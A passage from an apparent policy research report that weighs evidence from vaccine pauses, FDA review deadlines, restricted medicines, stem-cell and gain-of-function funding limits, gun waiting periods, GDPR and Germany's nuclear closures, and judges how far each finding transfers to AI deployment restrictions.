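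American polls show a similar pattern. In SurveyMonkey's *Poll*, the share of people wanting a vaccine who were willing to take J&J's fell from 47% to 19%, while confidence in vaccines overall held steady. COVID States Project's *Update on the Johnson & Johnson vaccine pause* found no evidence that the pause changed intentions to get vaccinated. CHDS's *COVID-19 Vaccine Hesitancy*, a summary from a Harvard research centre, describes a study that found no overall rise in hesitancy but more worry about side effects.

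*Impact of vaccine pause due to Thrombosis with thrombocytopenia syndrome* (Salmon, Schuh and colleagues, 2022) used an interrupted time series of 56,193 unvaccinated Americans. The share who were hesitant about vaccination rose by 0.7 percentage points a day before the pause and 0.4 points a day during it, then levelled off. These figures are hard to interpret because the unvaccinated group was shrinking. If 60 of 100 unvaccinated people are hesitant and ten willing ones get vaccinated, the hesitant share rises from 60% to 67% without anyone changing their mind. Northwestern University's *Attitudes toward vaccination more favorable after J and J vaccine pause* (2021) describes a better check, in which researchers questioned the same 1,143 unvaccinated people before and during the pause and found that their attitudes were stable.

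*Modeling Vaccination as a Diffusion Process* (Kohler, 2022), an undergraduate thesis, is the outlier. It estimates that the J&J pause left 11 million fewer Americans vaccinated by mid-June, which could have caused up to 500 extra COVID-19 deaths.

| Study | Pause | Outcome | Comparison | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jain and Lorgelly | AstraZeneca | Doses given | Countries that did not pause | No significant change |
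| Agosti and colleagues | AstraZeneca | Stated intentions | Countries that did not suspend | Hesitancy up 5 to 7 points |
| COVID States Project | J&J | Stated intentions | Surveys before the pause | No change found |
| Salmon and colleagues | J&J | Stated intentions | Earlier trend | Hesitancy rose until the pause ended |
| Kohler | J&J | Doses given | A model's forecast | 11 million fewer people vaccinated |

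Kohler's estimate of 11 million is weak evidence. It depends on a forecast of how many people would have been vaccinated without the pause. Vaccinations fell for every manufacturer, which Kohler interprets as distrust spreading from J&J to the others. But they would also have fallen for every manufacturer if most willing people had already been vaccinated, which is how the COVID States Project explains the slowdown. The whole country paused at once, so there was no unaffected state to compare against.

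The pause's effect on trust in vaccine safety monitoring depended on whether people already trusted the CDC, the US national public health agency. Among Americans who trusted the CDC, 47% told Salmon and colleagues that the pause increased their trust in the monitoring, and 13% said it reduced it. Among those who did not trust the CDC, 19% said the pause increased their trust and 52% said it reduced it. In a population split evenly between the two groups, the net gain and net loss would roughly cancel out.

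Pauses probably did the most harm when there was no substitute or when they did not end quickly. PLOS Blogs' *So What Was the Impact of Those Covid Vax Safety Pauses?* notes that South Africa had no other Covid vaccine in use when it paused J&J's, so its programme lost two weeks as a wave of infections was starting. Japan suspended its recommendation of the HPV vaccine, which protects against cervical cancer, in June 2013 while it investigated possible side effects. According to *Overcoming HPV Vaccine Hesitancy in Japan*, the suspension lasted more than eight years, partly because of media coverage, fear of lawsuits and disagreement among doctors.

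These findings meet the substitutes condition for an AI deployment pause when users have a similar product, as Fable 5 users did with Opus 4.8. Leakage differs, because a VPN can restore access to a chatbot but not to a vaccine. The mechanism also differs, because a vaccine pause gives regulators time to investigate reports of harm, while an AI pause may also give the developer time to repair the product. Users of a paused AI system will probably switch to a close substitute, as Italians did with vaccines, and may be slow to return. The size of the change in trust doesn't carry over to AI, and these studies can't be used to estimate how much misuse an AI pause would prevent.

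### Faster drug review

Under a 1992 law, American drug companies pay fees to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which must in return review new drugs by set deadlines. Congress later set the deadlines at ten months for a standard review and six for a priority review, according to Harvard Magazine's *Prescription for Error?* (2008).

Philipson, Berndt and colleagues (2008), in *Cost-benefit analysis of the FDA*, used sales figures to estimate the value of getting drugs to market sooner under the Prescription Drug User Fee Act. They put it at $14 billion to $31 billion for companies and patients together, or 140,000 to 310,000 life-years. To set an upper limit on the harm, they blamed the law for every drug that was submitted in its first two phases and later withdrawn for safety reasons, and assumed that those drugs had helped nobody. This gave a loss of 56,000 life-years, well below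 the gain.

However, their harm estimate relied on side effects that people had reported to the FDA, and many go unreported. The most important case is the painkiller Vioxx, which its maker withdrew in 2004. Graham and colleagues estimated in 2005, from Californian patients' medical records, that it had caused 88,000 to 140,000 serious heart attacks in the United States, about 44% of them fatal. An FDA official dismissed these figures as the product of a model. Even the lower figure implies about 39,000 deaths, or over 600,000 life-years at 16 years lost per death. That is more than ten times the supposed upper limit on harm and about twice the largest estimated gain.

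This doesn't prove that faster review did more harm than good, because the FDA might have approved Vioxx anyway. Nobody knows how likely a slower review was to keep it off the market, but if the chance was 25%, the expected loss from faster review would be about 155,000 life-years, close to the lowest estimate of the gain.

Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn (2008) studied the FDA's review deadlines, using approval times for all drugs with new active ingredients from 1950 to 2004. According to Relias Media's *News Briefs*, drugs approved in the two months before a deadline were four to five times as likely as others to need a serious safety warning or be withdrawn later. Vioxx was one of them. The FDA then found errors in the data. KFF Health News' *Revised Study Maintains Link Between FDA Approvals Made Soon Before Deadlines* reports that, after correction, 15% of the 88 drugs approved near a deadline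 between 1993 and 2005 had severe safety problems. Carpenter maintained that the conclusion still held. But 15% of 88 is only about 13 drugs, so the margin of error is roughly 7% to 22%.

In the original results, drugs approved just before the deadline had more problems than drugs that missed it, which makes it more plausible that reviewers rushed to meet the deadline. If the only explanation were that drugs with worrying data take longer to review, the drugs that missed the deadline should have had the most problems. The extra months may also have helped reviewers catch problems in those drugs.

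The closest AI equivalent to FDA review is pre-release testing. In both, more time may help examiners find faults. But FDA reviewers mostly assess trials that a company has already finished, while AI testers produce new evidence and the developer can change the model in response. A seriously ill patient may also have no other treatment, while a user waiting for a new AI model usually has the previous one. The estimates in dollars and life-years therefore don't carry over to AI.

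The deadline finding suggests that a fixed launch date may lead to more faults after release. To test this, researchers would need the planned and actual release dates of many models, and a count of serious faults found after release, collected in the same way for each model.

### Restricted medicines

Some medicines are available only through a vetting programme, which makes them the closest medical counterpart to trusted access. Isotretinoin, a treatment for severe acne, can cause serious birth defects. Since 2006 the US programme iPLEDGE has required patients, prescribers, pharmacies and wholesalers to register. *What Is the Best Approach to Reducing Birth Defects Associated with Isotretinoin?* explains that women who could become pregnant need two negative pregnancy tests before starting, another test every month and two forms of contraception. The FDA asked for a stricter system because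 an earlier programme, SMART, had limited success.

Sources disagree about whether iPLEDGE did better. *Isotretinoin; A review on the Utilization Pattern in Pregnancy* describes a comparison of the two programmes among patients of Kaiser Permanente, a Californian health provider, and says that the risk of exposing a foetus to the drug fell significantly. *Compliance with the European Pregnancy Prevention Programme in Isotretinoin Treatment* concludes from comparative data that iPLEDGE did not significantly reduce exposure. The Kaiser study covered 9,912 courses of treatment but only 29 exposures, too few to detect a moderate benefit. If each programme accounted for half of the courses, the difference would be statistically significant only if the exposures split about 21 to 8, a fall of about 60%.

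According to the second review, 0.65% of patients had a reported pregnancy in iPLEDGE's first year, and 0.3% to 0.5% a year did afterwards. *Using Natural Language Processing to Examine the Uptake, Content, and Readability* summarises a study of four Canadian provinces, where the rate under a voluntary programme was similar, at 0.31% to 0.62% of users. The comparison is rough because iPLEDGE's monthly testing may detect early pregnancies that Canadian records miss, which would make iPLEDGE look worse than it is. Contraceptive use barely changed after iPLEDGE began, but isotretinoin prescriptions fell, so some patients probably went without a drug that would have helped them.

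Clozapine is the only drug the FDA has approved for schizophrenia that doesn't respond to other treatments. It can destroy the white blood cells that fight infection, and eight patients in Finland died of this soon after its launch there in the 1970s. Several countries withdrew it. The FDA approved it in 1989 with compulsory blood tests, and from 2015 a single national programme required prescribers and pharmacies to be certified, patients to be registered, and a test result before each supply. *Physician Experiences With and Perspectives on Clozapine Prescribing* notes that by the late 2000s, in 44 states, fewer than 10% of people with schizophrenia were taking it, although about 30% have the form it treats.

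In February 2025 the FDA said that it no longer expected anyone to comply with the clozapine programme, and it formally ended the programme in June. *Discontinuation of the Clozapine Risk Evaluation and Mitigation Strategy* explains that the danger is greatest in the first month and minimal after a year. The FDA still recommends the blood tests but no longer makes access to the drug depend on them.

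Preusch, Hill and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of 2025 REMS discontinuation on clozapine prescribing*, studied the records of 201,335 patients. The rate of new clozapine prescriptions did not jump when the REMS safety rules ended in 2025, but then rose gradually from 12 per 10,000 patients a month to 26 by April 2026. They interpret this as doctors slowly changing their habits.

However, new prescriptions fell from an average of 154 a month before the change to 140 after it. The rate rose because the number of patients in the calculation fell by about 40%. If the patients who disappeared from the data came mostly from clinics that rarely used clozapine, the rate could have risen without any change in how doctors prescribed. The study also has no comparison group and does not measure blood disorders, so it can't show whether ending the programme did any harm.

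The table applies the transfer test to trusted access for AI models with strong cybersecurity functions.

| Condition | Restricted medicines | Trusted access to AI | Match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mechanism | Tests and advice protect patients from side effects | Vetting keeps out people who want to harm others | No |
| Leakage | Pharmacies control the supply | Attackers may steal accounts or use open-weight models | Weak |
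| Substitutes | None approved for clozapine's main use | Weaker public models, and equal ones within months | No |
| Reversibility | A doctor can stop the drug but not undo a birth defect | A developer can close an account but not undo an attack | Yes |
| Countable outcome | Pregnancies and blood counts | Patches, but not prevented attacks | Partial |

Medicine provides no usable estimate of how many attacks trusted access prevents, because patients want to avoid the harm that these programmes target, whereas criminals want to cause it. The comparison is closer for lost benefits, since registration and paperwork can deter legitimate users in both fields. Isotretinoin prescriptions fell when the paperwork increased, so AI developers have reason to record how many eligible defenders never apply, give up or wait too long. The size of that loss will differ, because a security team can often use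 a public model instead.

### What medicine can measure

Drug companies usually have to run randomised trials before approval, so regulators know roughly what patients lose when a drug becomes unavailable. AI developers have much weaker evidence about what users lose when a system becomes unavailable, and METR found that this evidence is becoming harder to collect. Medicine has a smaller advantage in evidence on the effects of restrictions, because nobody randomised the vaccine pauses or the end of clozapine's programme, and researchers had to use the same imperfect methods they use for AI.

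Medicines also stay the same. The clozapine that doctors prescribe today is the same molecule that the FDA approved in 1989, so old safety studies still apply. Trials of AI go out of date much sooner, because providers keep changing their models.

Medicine's third advantage is that it can count harm. European regulators could compare 30 reports of clots with about five million vaccinated people and with the usual rate of clots. For most AI misuse, nobody has published the number of incidents, the number of users or the usual rate without AI. A register of AI incidents would provide only the number of incidents, and it could miss most of them, as voluntary reports probably did with Vioxx. Medical records were much more useful in that case because they covered patients whether or not anyone suspected the drug. The nearest AI equivalent would be for reviewers to check a random sample of conversations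 for misuse, whether or not a filter had flagged them.

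## Findings from research moratoria, waiting periods, data rules and nuclear closures

Governments have also limited research funding, made gun buyers wait, tightened rules on personal data and closed working nuclear power stations. Economists have studied most of these measures with the same methods that researchers now use for AI. Their studies show fairly clearly where a restricted activity moves, but seldom how much harm the restriction prevents.

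### The 2001 limits on stem-cell funding

Human embryonic stem cells can develop into any type of cell in the body, but scientists must take them from embryos. In August 2001 President George W. Bush allowed federal grants only for research on cell lines that already existed. Scientists could still use private or state money for newer lines if they kept that work in separate laboratories. The previous administration had invited grant applications but never awarded any grants, so Bush's policy was a restriction only compared with what scientists had expected.

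Furman, Murray and Stern (2012), in *Growing Stem Cells*, used citations to measure the policy's effect. They took 16 early articles on these cells and counted the papers citing those articles each year, separately for authors in the United States and elsewhere. They did the same for 51 articles on RNA interference, a method of switching genes off that American scientists had pioneered at the same time. The policy did not affect that field, so they used it to estimate what the American share of stem-cell research would have been without the policy.

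American follow-on research was 59% below the expected level in 2002 and 2003 and 29% below it from 2004 to 2007, though the gap was no longer statistically significant by 2007. The leading 25 universities recovered almost completely, while other American institutions recovered only partly. Harvard, for example, founded a stem-cell institute in 2004 and had raised about $50 million from donors by 2006. The number of papers Americans wrote with foreign partners fell only in 2001.

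The estimate for 2001 is harder to believe. American research was already 51% below the expected level that year, but Bush didn't announce the policy until August, and Furman and colleagues say a project takes six to twelve months from start to publication. They attribute the early fall to uncertainty after the 2000 election. But the result was not clear until December, and most papers published in the first half of 2001 must have been under way by then. Something else probably contributed to the fall, and it may also have affected the later figures.

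Vakili, McGahan and colleagues (2015), in *Progress in Human Embryonic Stem Cell Research in the United States*, instead concluded that the policy had no significant effect on the total amount of American work. They counted 1,847 papers on human embryonic stem cells up to 2010 and found that 34% had an American author, the same share as in RNA interference and slightly higher than in other stem-cell research.

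Much of this disagreement is about timing. Only 42 of the 1,847 papers appeared in the first five years after the cells were discovered in 1998. Even if the policy had prevented every American paper in those years, the overall American share would have fallen by less than one percentage point. A count made up mostly of papers from the late 2000s therefore can't rule out a large early loss. The studies also measure different things, because a paper can cite an early stem-cell article without using the cells.

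Both studies found that the research moved. Almost 30% of American papers on these cells had a foreign co-author. Americans in this field worked with partners in countries with permissive rules 3.9 times as often as with partners in restrictive countries, compared with 1.5 times in the two comparison fields. Within the United States, publications rose in the states that began funding the research in 2005 and 2006 and declined in those that never did. According to Furman and colleagues, though, little state money had arrived when the recovery began, so state funding can't explain the start of the recovery.

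The policy probably had more effect on the work it targeted. Vakili and colleagues cite a study by Moon and Cho, who found that American scientists lost ground in creating new cell lines. Such work made up less than 10% of papers on these cells, so the loss would barely change the total. Countries with stricter rules also had larger gaps. Those that restricted the research itself, such as Germany and Italy, produced 11% of the papers on these cells but 25% of those on RNA interference. Other differences between countries may explain part of that gap.

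The closest AI equivalent is a development pause in one country or a ban on using public money for certain kinds of training. Researchers would again have reason to look for other funding or foreign partners. But most money for frontier AI is private, so a limit on public grants would affect universities far more than the leading companies. An AI project may also need a large computing cluster, which is harder to replace than a grant for a small laboratory. The direction of the finding may therefore apply to academic AI research, but the 59% figure does not.

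Neither study estimates how far the policy achieved its aim. Bush objected to the destruction of embryos, so measuring the benefit would require estimating how many embryos scientists would have used without the policy and accounting for those used abroad after the work moved.

### The gain-of-function pause

In October 2014 the US government stopped new funding for experiments that could make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous or more contagious in mammals. It also asked scientists who already had funding to pause voluntarily. The pause stopped 21 projects, but the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, later exempted ten of them. The government lifted the pause in December 2017, when it introduced a new review for risky proposals.

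This pause closely parallels a development pause with case-by-case exemptions, but no published study seems to have estimated what would have happened without it. The number of accidents doesn't help estimate its effect. If the stopped projects had together carried a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing an outbreak each year, there would still have been a 99.7% chance of no outbreak over three years had they continued.

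The effect on research would be easier to study. Researchers could count citations to the main papers published before 2014, as Furman and colleagues did for stem cells, and compare the citations from American and foreign authors. A field of virology outside the pause could serve as a comparison group if the affected scientists did not move into it. The exempted projects would be a poor comparison group because the NIH chose them for reasons that also affect what they produced.

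### Waiting periods for handguns

Some American states make people wait a few days between buying a handgun and receiving it. The delay is meant to outlast a burst of anger or a suicidal impulse. Unlike the stem-cell studies, research on these laws measures the harm the laws target.

Luca, Malhotra and Poliquin (2017), in *Handgun Waiting Periods Reduce Gun Deaths*, used difference-in-differences to compare states that changed their laws between 1970 and 2014 with states that did not. They estimate that waiting periods cut gun homicides by about 17% (confidence interval roughly 5% to 28%), or 36 deaths a year in an average state. Non-gun homicides did not rise significantly, so there is little sign that people switched to other weapons.

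The study also examined the Brady Act, a federal law that forced 19 states to introduce a five-day wait between 1994 and 1998. Because Congress imposed the change, the states' own crime trends are less likely to explain its timing. The estimated effect was again 17%.

But the Brady Act also introduced background checks, so the estimate depends on separating the effects of the two measures. A simple model of the waiting period alone gives a 10% fall in gun homicides, which is not statistically significant. The estimate rises to 16% when the model includes background checks, and to 17% with further adjustments. Separating the effects relies heavily on eight states that gained background checks in those years without a new waiting period, most of them because they could check buyers instantly.

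Another doubt is that part of the fall in gun homicides could have started before the laws. In a year-by-year version of the full 1970–2014 analysis, the gap between actual and expected gun homicides widened steadily, from about 4% below the expected level two years before a waiting period began to 7% one year before, 10% in the year of adoption and 16% the year after. Neither of the gaps before adoption is statistically significant, and Luca and colleagues conclude that the effect appears only after adoption.

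*State Policies Regulating Firearms and Changes in Firearm Mortality* (Schell, Smart and colleagues, 2024) found almost no effect of waiting periods on gun homicides. It estimated a 1% fall, with an interval from a 13% fall to a 14% rise. The model estimated the effects of ten types of gun law together, using data from 1979 to 2019 and year-to-year changes in deaths over the five years after each law began. It assumes in advance that one law is unlikely to change deaths by more than about 20%, which pulls estimates towards zero. Even if this assumption had halved the estimate, the figure without it would be only about 2%.

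The two intervals overlap between about 5% and 13%, so both studies are compatible with a modest reduction. The studies also define waiting periods differently. Luca and colleagues count any mandatory delay, including one caused by a permit system, while Schell and colleagues combine the effects of 24-hour and seven-day waits.

The first study estimates a 7% to 11% fall in gun suicides. When it includes a separate long-term trend for each state and other controls, the estimated fall shrinks to about 1%, and suicides by other methods rise by about 5%. Schell and colleagues estimate a 2% fall in gun suicides, with considerable uncertainty.

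Powell (2026), in *Imperfect Synthetic Controls*, found a much larger effect when Wisconsin repealed its 48-hour wait in June 2015. Handgun suicides over the next four years were about 30% higher than the estimate of what would have happened without the repeal. Wisconsin's rate was unusually high before the repeal, so no weighted mix of the eight comparison states (a synthetic control) could match it. Powell therefore built a synthetic control for every state, including some that used Wisconsin. A jump in Wisconsin's rate after the repeal also raises those synthetic controls, and the gap between them and the states they imitate provides evidence of the effect.

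This uses more data, but only 10% of the final estimate comes from comparing Wisconsin with its own synthetic control. The result is barely significant (p = 0.046). Indiana and Mississippi, which together account for more than half of the weight, do not appear in the article's list of comparison states, so the table's labels may be wrong. *Trends and Disparities in Non-fatal Firearm Injuries among Working-Age Adults* summarises the wider research as suggesting that waiting periods may reduce gun suicides, with limited evidence on homicides.

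An AI developer could copy the mechanism by making new users wait a few days before using a risky function. This might discourage someone who, in a moment of anger, wants to make a humiliating picture of a former partner. However, that person could find another image tool within minutes, whereas a gun buyer has fewer quick alternatives. The wait would probably do little against fraudsters or organised attackers, who plan ahead and can apply for access early. Delaying a model's public release works differently, because all users wait for the same date and can act on an impulse immediately after it.

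None of these studies measures how the wait affects legitimate buyers, such as someone who wants a gun for protection against a violent partner. The evidence therefore covers the restriction's benefits much better than its harms.

### Data protection and Android apps

The GDPR took effect in May 2018. It required app developers to ask permission before using personal data for purposes such as targeted advertising, and to let people see, correct and delete their data. These requirements raised the cost of running an app and reduced what developers could earn from it.

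Janßen, Kesler and colleagues (2022), in *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps*, followed 4.1 million apps in Google's Play Store from 2016 to 2019. They report that GDPR led about a third of available apps to leave the store and the number of new apps fell by half in the following quarters. ITIF (2022), an American think tank, puts the fall in new apps at 47.2%.

They then modeled which apps people choose and when developers find it worthwhile to launch one. By comparing the long-run market with and without the GDPR, they estimate that the law reduces both total app use and consumer surplus (the value people get from a product beyond what they pay for it) by about a third. Nobody has observed this long-run loss, and the estimate depends on the model's prediction of how the market would have developed.

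The loss is large partly because it is hard to predict which apps will succeed. Suppose developers would launch 1,000 apps, ten of which would become popular. If the law stops half of the launches at random, users lose about five popular apps. If it mostly stops projects that their developers already expected to fail, users may lose only one.

According to a 2022 University of Oxford critique, the study probably overestimates how many apps left because of the law, since it has no control group and omits an important variable. For example, if Google had removed 20% of all apps in the same months because they were abandoned, the law would explain only 13 percentage points of the 33% that disappeared. The lack of a control group also weakens the finding on new apps, since growth in the app market might have been slowing anyway.

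A good control group is hard to find because the Play Store operates worldwide and the GDPR covers any app that offers its services to people in the EU. Apps available only outside Europe might work, if their developers did not also adopt the European rules. Even then, the comparison would be imperfect because developers who avoid Europe may differ in size and ambition from those who don't.

NBER's *Impacts of the European Union's Data Protection Regulations* provides some evidence of a privacy benefit, reporting that European apps became less intrusive. This could mean that developers changed their apps or that intrusive apps left the store. For example, if 40 of 100 apps collect users' locations and 33 apps leave, including 20 of those 40, the share collecting locations falls from 40% to about 30% even if the remaining apps don't change. People who used the departed apps may still have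 gained privacy, but they lost the apps.

The study can't show whether this gain outweighs the loss, because it measures consumer surplus from how people use apps, not from the value of their privacy. Janßen and colleagues leave the question open in their abstract, which refers to the law's costs "whatever the privacy benefits".

For AI, the closest match is a rule that raises the cost of release, such as mandatory testing or documentation. Small companies that build products on top of AI models resemble app developers, and some would probably not launch if compliance cost more than they expected to earn. The few companies that train frontier models are a poorer match, because they can spread the cost over many customers. The record of late AI releases in the EU suggests that they are also more likely to postpone a European launch than to abandon it, but that record omits any product that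 a company decided not to build.

### Germany's nuclear closures

After the Fukushima accident in March 2011, Germany closed eight of its 17 nuclear reactors, and it closed the last three in April 2023. The closures were meant to remove the risk of an accident and limit radioactive waste, but they also removed a large source of electricity that produced almost no air pollution.

Jarvis, Deschenes and Jha, in *The Private and External Costs of Germany's Nuclear Phase-Out* (2022), estimated that coal plants and net imports replaced most of the nuclear power Germany lost by closing reactors. No closely comparable country had kept all its reactors, so they trained a machine-learning model on hourly data to learn how each power plant responded to conditions such as demand. They then used the model to predict which plants would have run if the reactors had stayed open.

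Burning more coal increased air pollution, and the researchers estimated the resulting deaths from earlier studies of pollution and health rather than counting them directly. In a 2019 working paper, they estimated the total cost at about $12 billion a year, including some 1,100 additional deaths annually. The journal version gives a lower range of €3 billion to €8 billion a year, mostly from deaths due to air pollution. The total depends on assumptions such as the value of a lost year of life. It would also be too high if the closures led Germany to build wind and solar power faster than it otherwise would have.

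The closures present the same difficulty as catastrophic misuse of AI, because their benefit is a lower chance of a rare disaster. If a severe accident would cost €300 billion, closures costing €3 billion a year would have to reduce the annual chance of an accident by one percentage point to be justified, and closures costing €8 billion a year by 2.7 points. Jarvis and his co-authors argue that the benefits exceed the costs only for someone who greatly overestimates the risk or cost of an accident.

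Withdrawing an AI system could have a similar effect if users moved to a more harmful substitute. Suppose each use of a chatbot causes one unit of harm on average, and each use of an unfiltered alternative causes four. If 30% of use moves to the alternative, withdrawal prevents one unit of harm per former use but adds 1.2. Harm would fall only if less than 25% moved.

Electricity is an extreme case because people need nearly as much of it after a closure, so other plants replace almost all of the lost supply. People can often do without a chatbot or switch to something less harmful, such as a search engine. The harm from a unit of coal power is also much better known than the harm from a conversation with an unfiltered model. The German study is a reason to check what users will switch to when an AI system is restricted, but its euro figures don't apply to AI.

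### Comparing the four fields

The table's last column applies the transfer test from the discussion of medicine. "Direction" means that the kind of effect may carry over to AI, but not its size.

| Restriction | Size of effect | Persistence | Main channel of leakage | Transfer to AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stem-cell funding limits | US follow-on research down 59% in 2002–03, but no significant loss in total papers up to 2010 | Mostly gone by 2007 | Foreign partners, private and state money | Direction, for academic research |
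| Gain-of-function pause | Not measured | Not measured | Not measured | None |
| Handgun waiting periods | Gun homicides down 17% in one study and 1% in another | At least four years in the study that found 17% | Possibly other methods of suicide | Analogy, except for impulsive misuse |
| GDPR and Android apps | New apps down by about half, exits of up to a third | Permanent in a model, not observed | Not measured | Direction, for small companies building on AI |
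| German nuclear closures | €3 billion to €8 billion a year in costs | As long as coal and imports fill the gap | Coal power and imports | Direction, where users need a substitute |

Restricted activity moved when a ready alternative existed, as in both stem-cell studies and the German study. The alternative could be worse than what people lost, since stem-cell scientists accepted the extra work of separate laboratories and international projects. Waiting periods are a partial exception, because killings without guns did not rise significantly, although some estimates show more suicides by other methods. Recording how much people already use the likely substitutes before an AI restriction begins would therefore help researchers measure any shift.

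The size of the effect also depends heavily on the choice of counterfactual. The fall in American stem-cell research looks large compared with RNA interference research, but compared with other stem-cell research it is significant only in 2002 and 2003. Furman and colleagues reject the second comparison because scientists could move between the two kinds of stem-cell work, so the policy probably affected both. The homicide estimates differ just as much between two models of gun laws. A sensible first estimate for an AI restriction would report results for several comparison groups, including one that users of the restricted system could not easily have joined.
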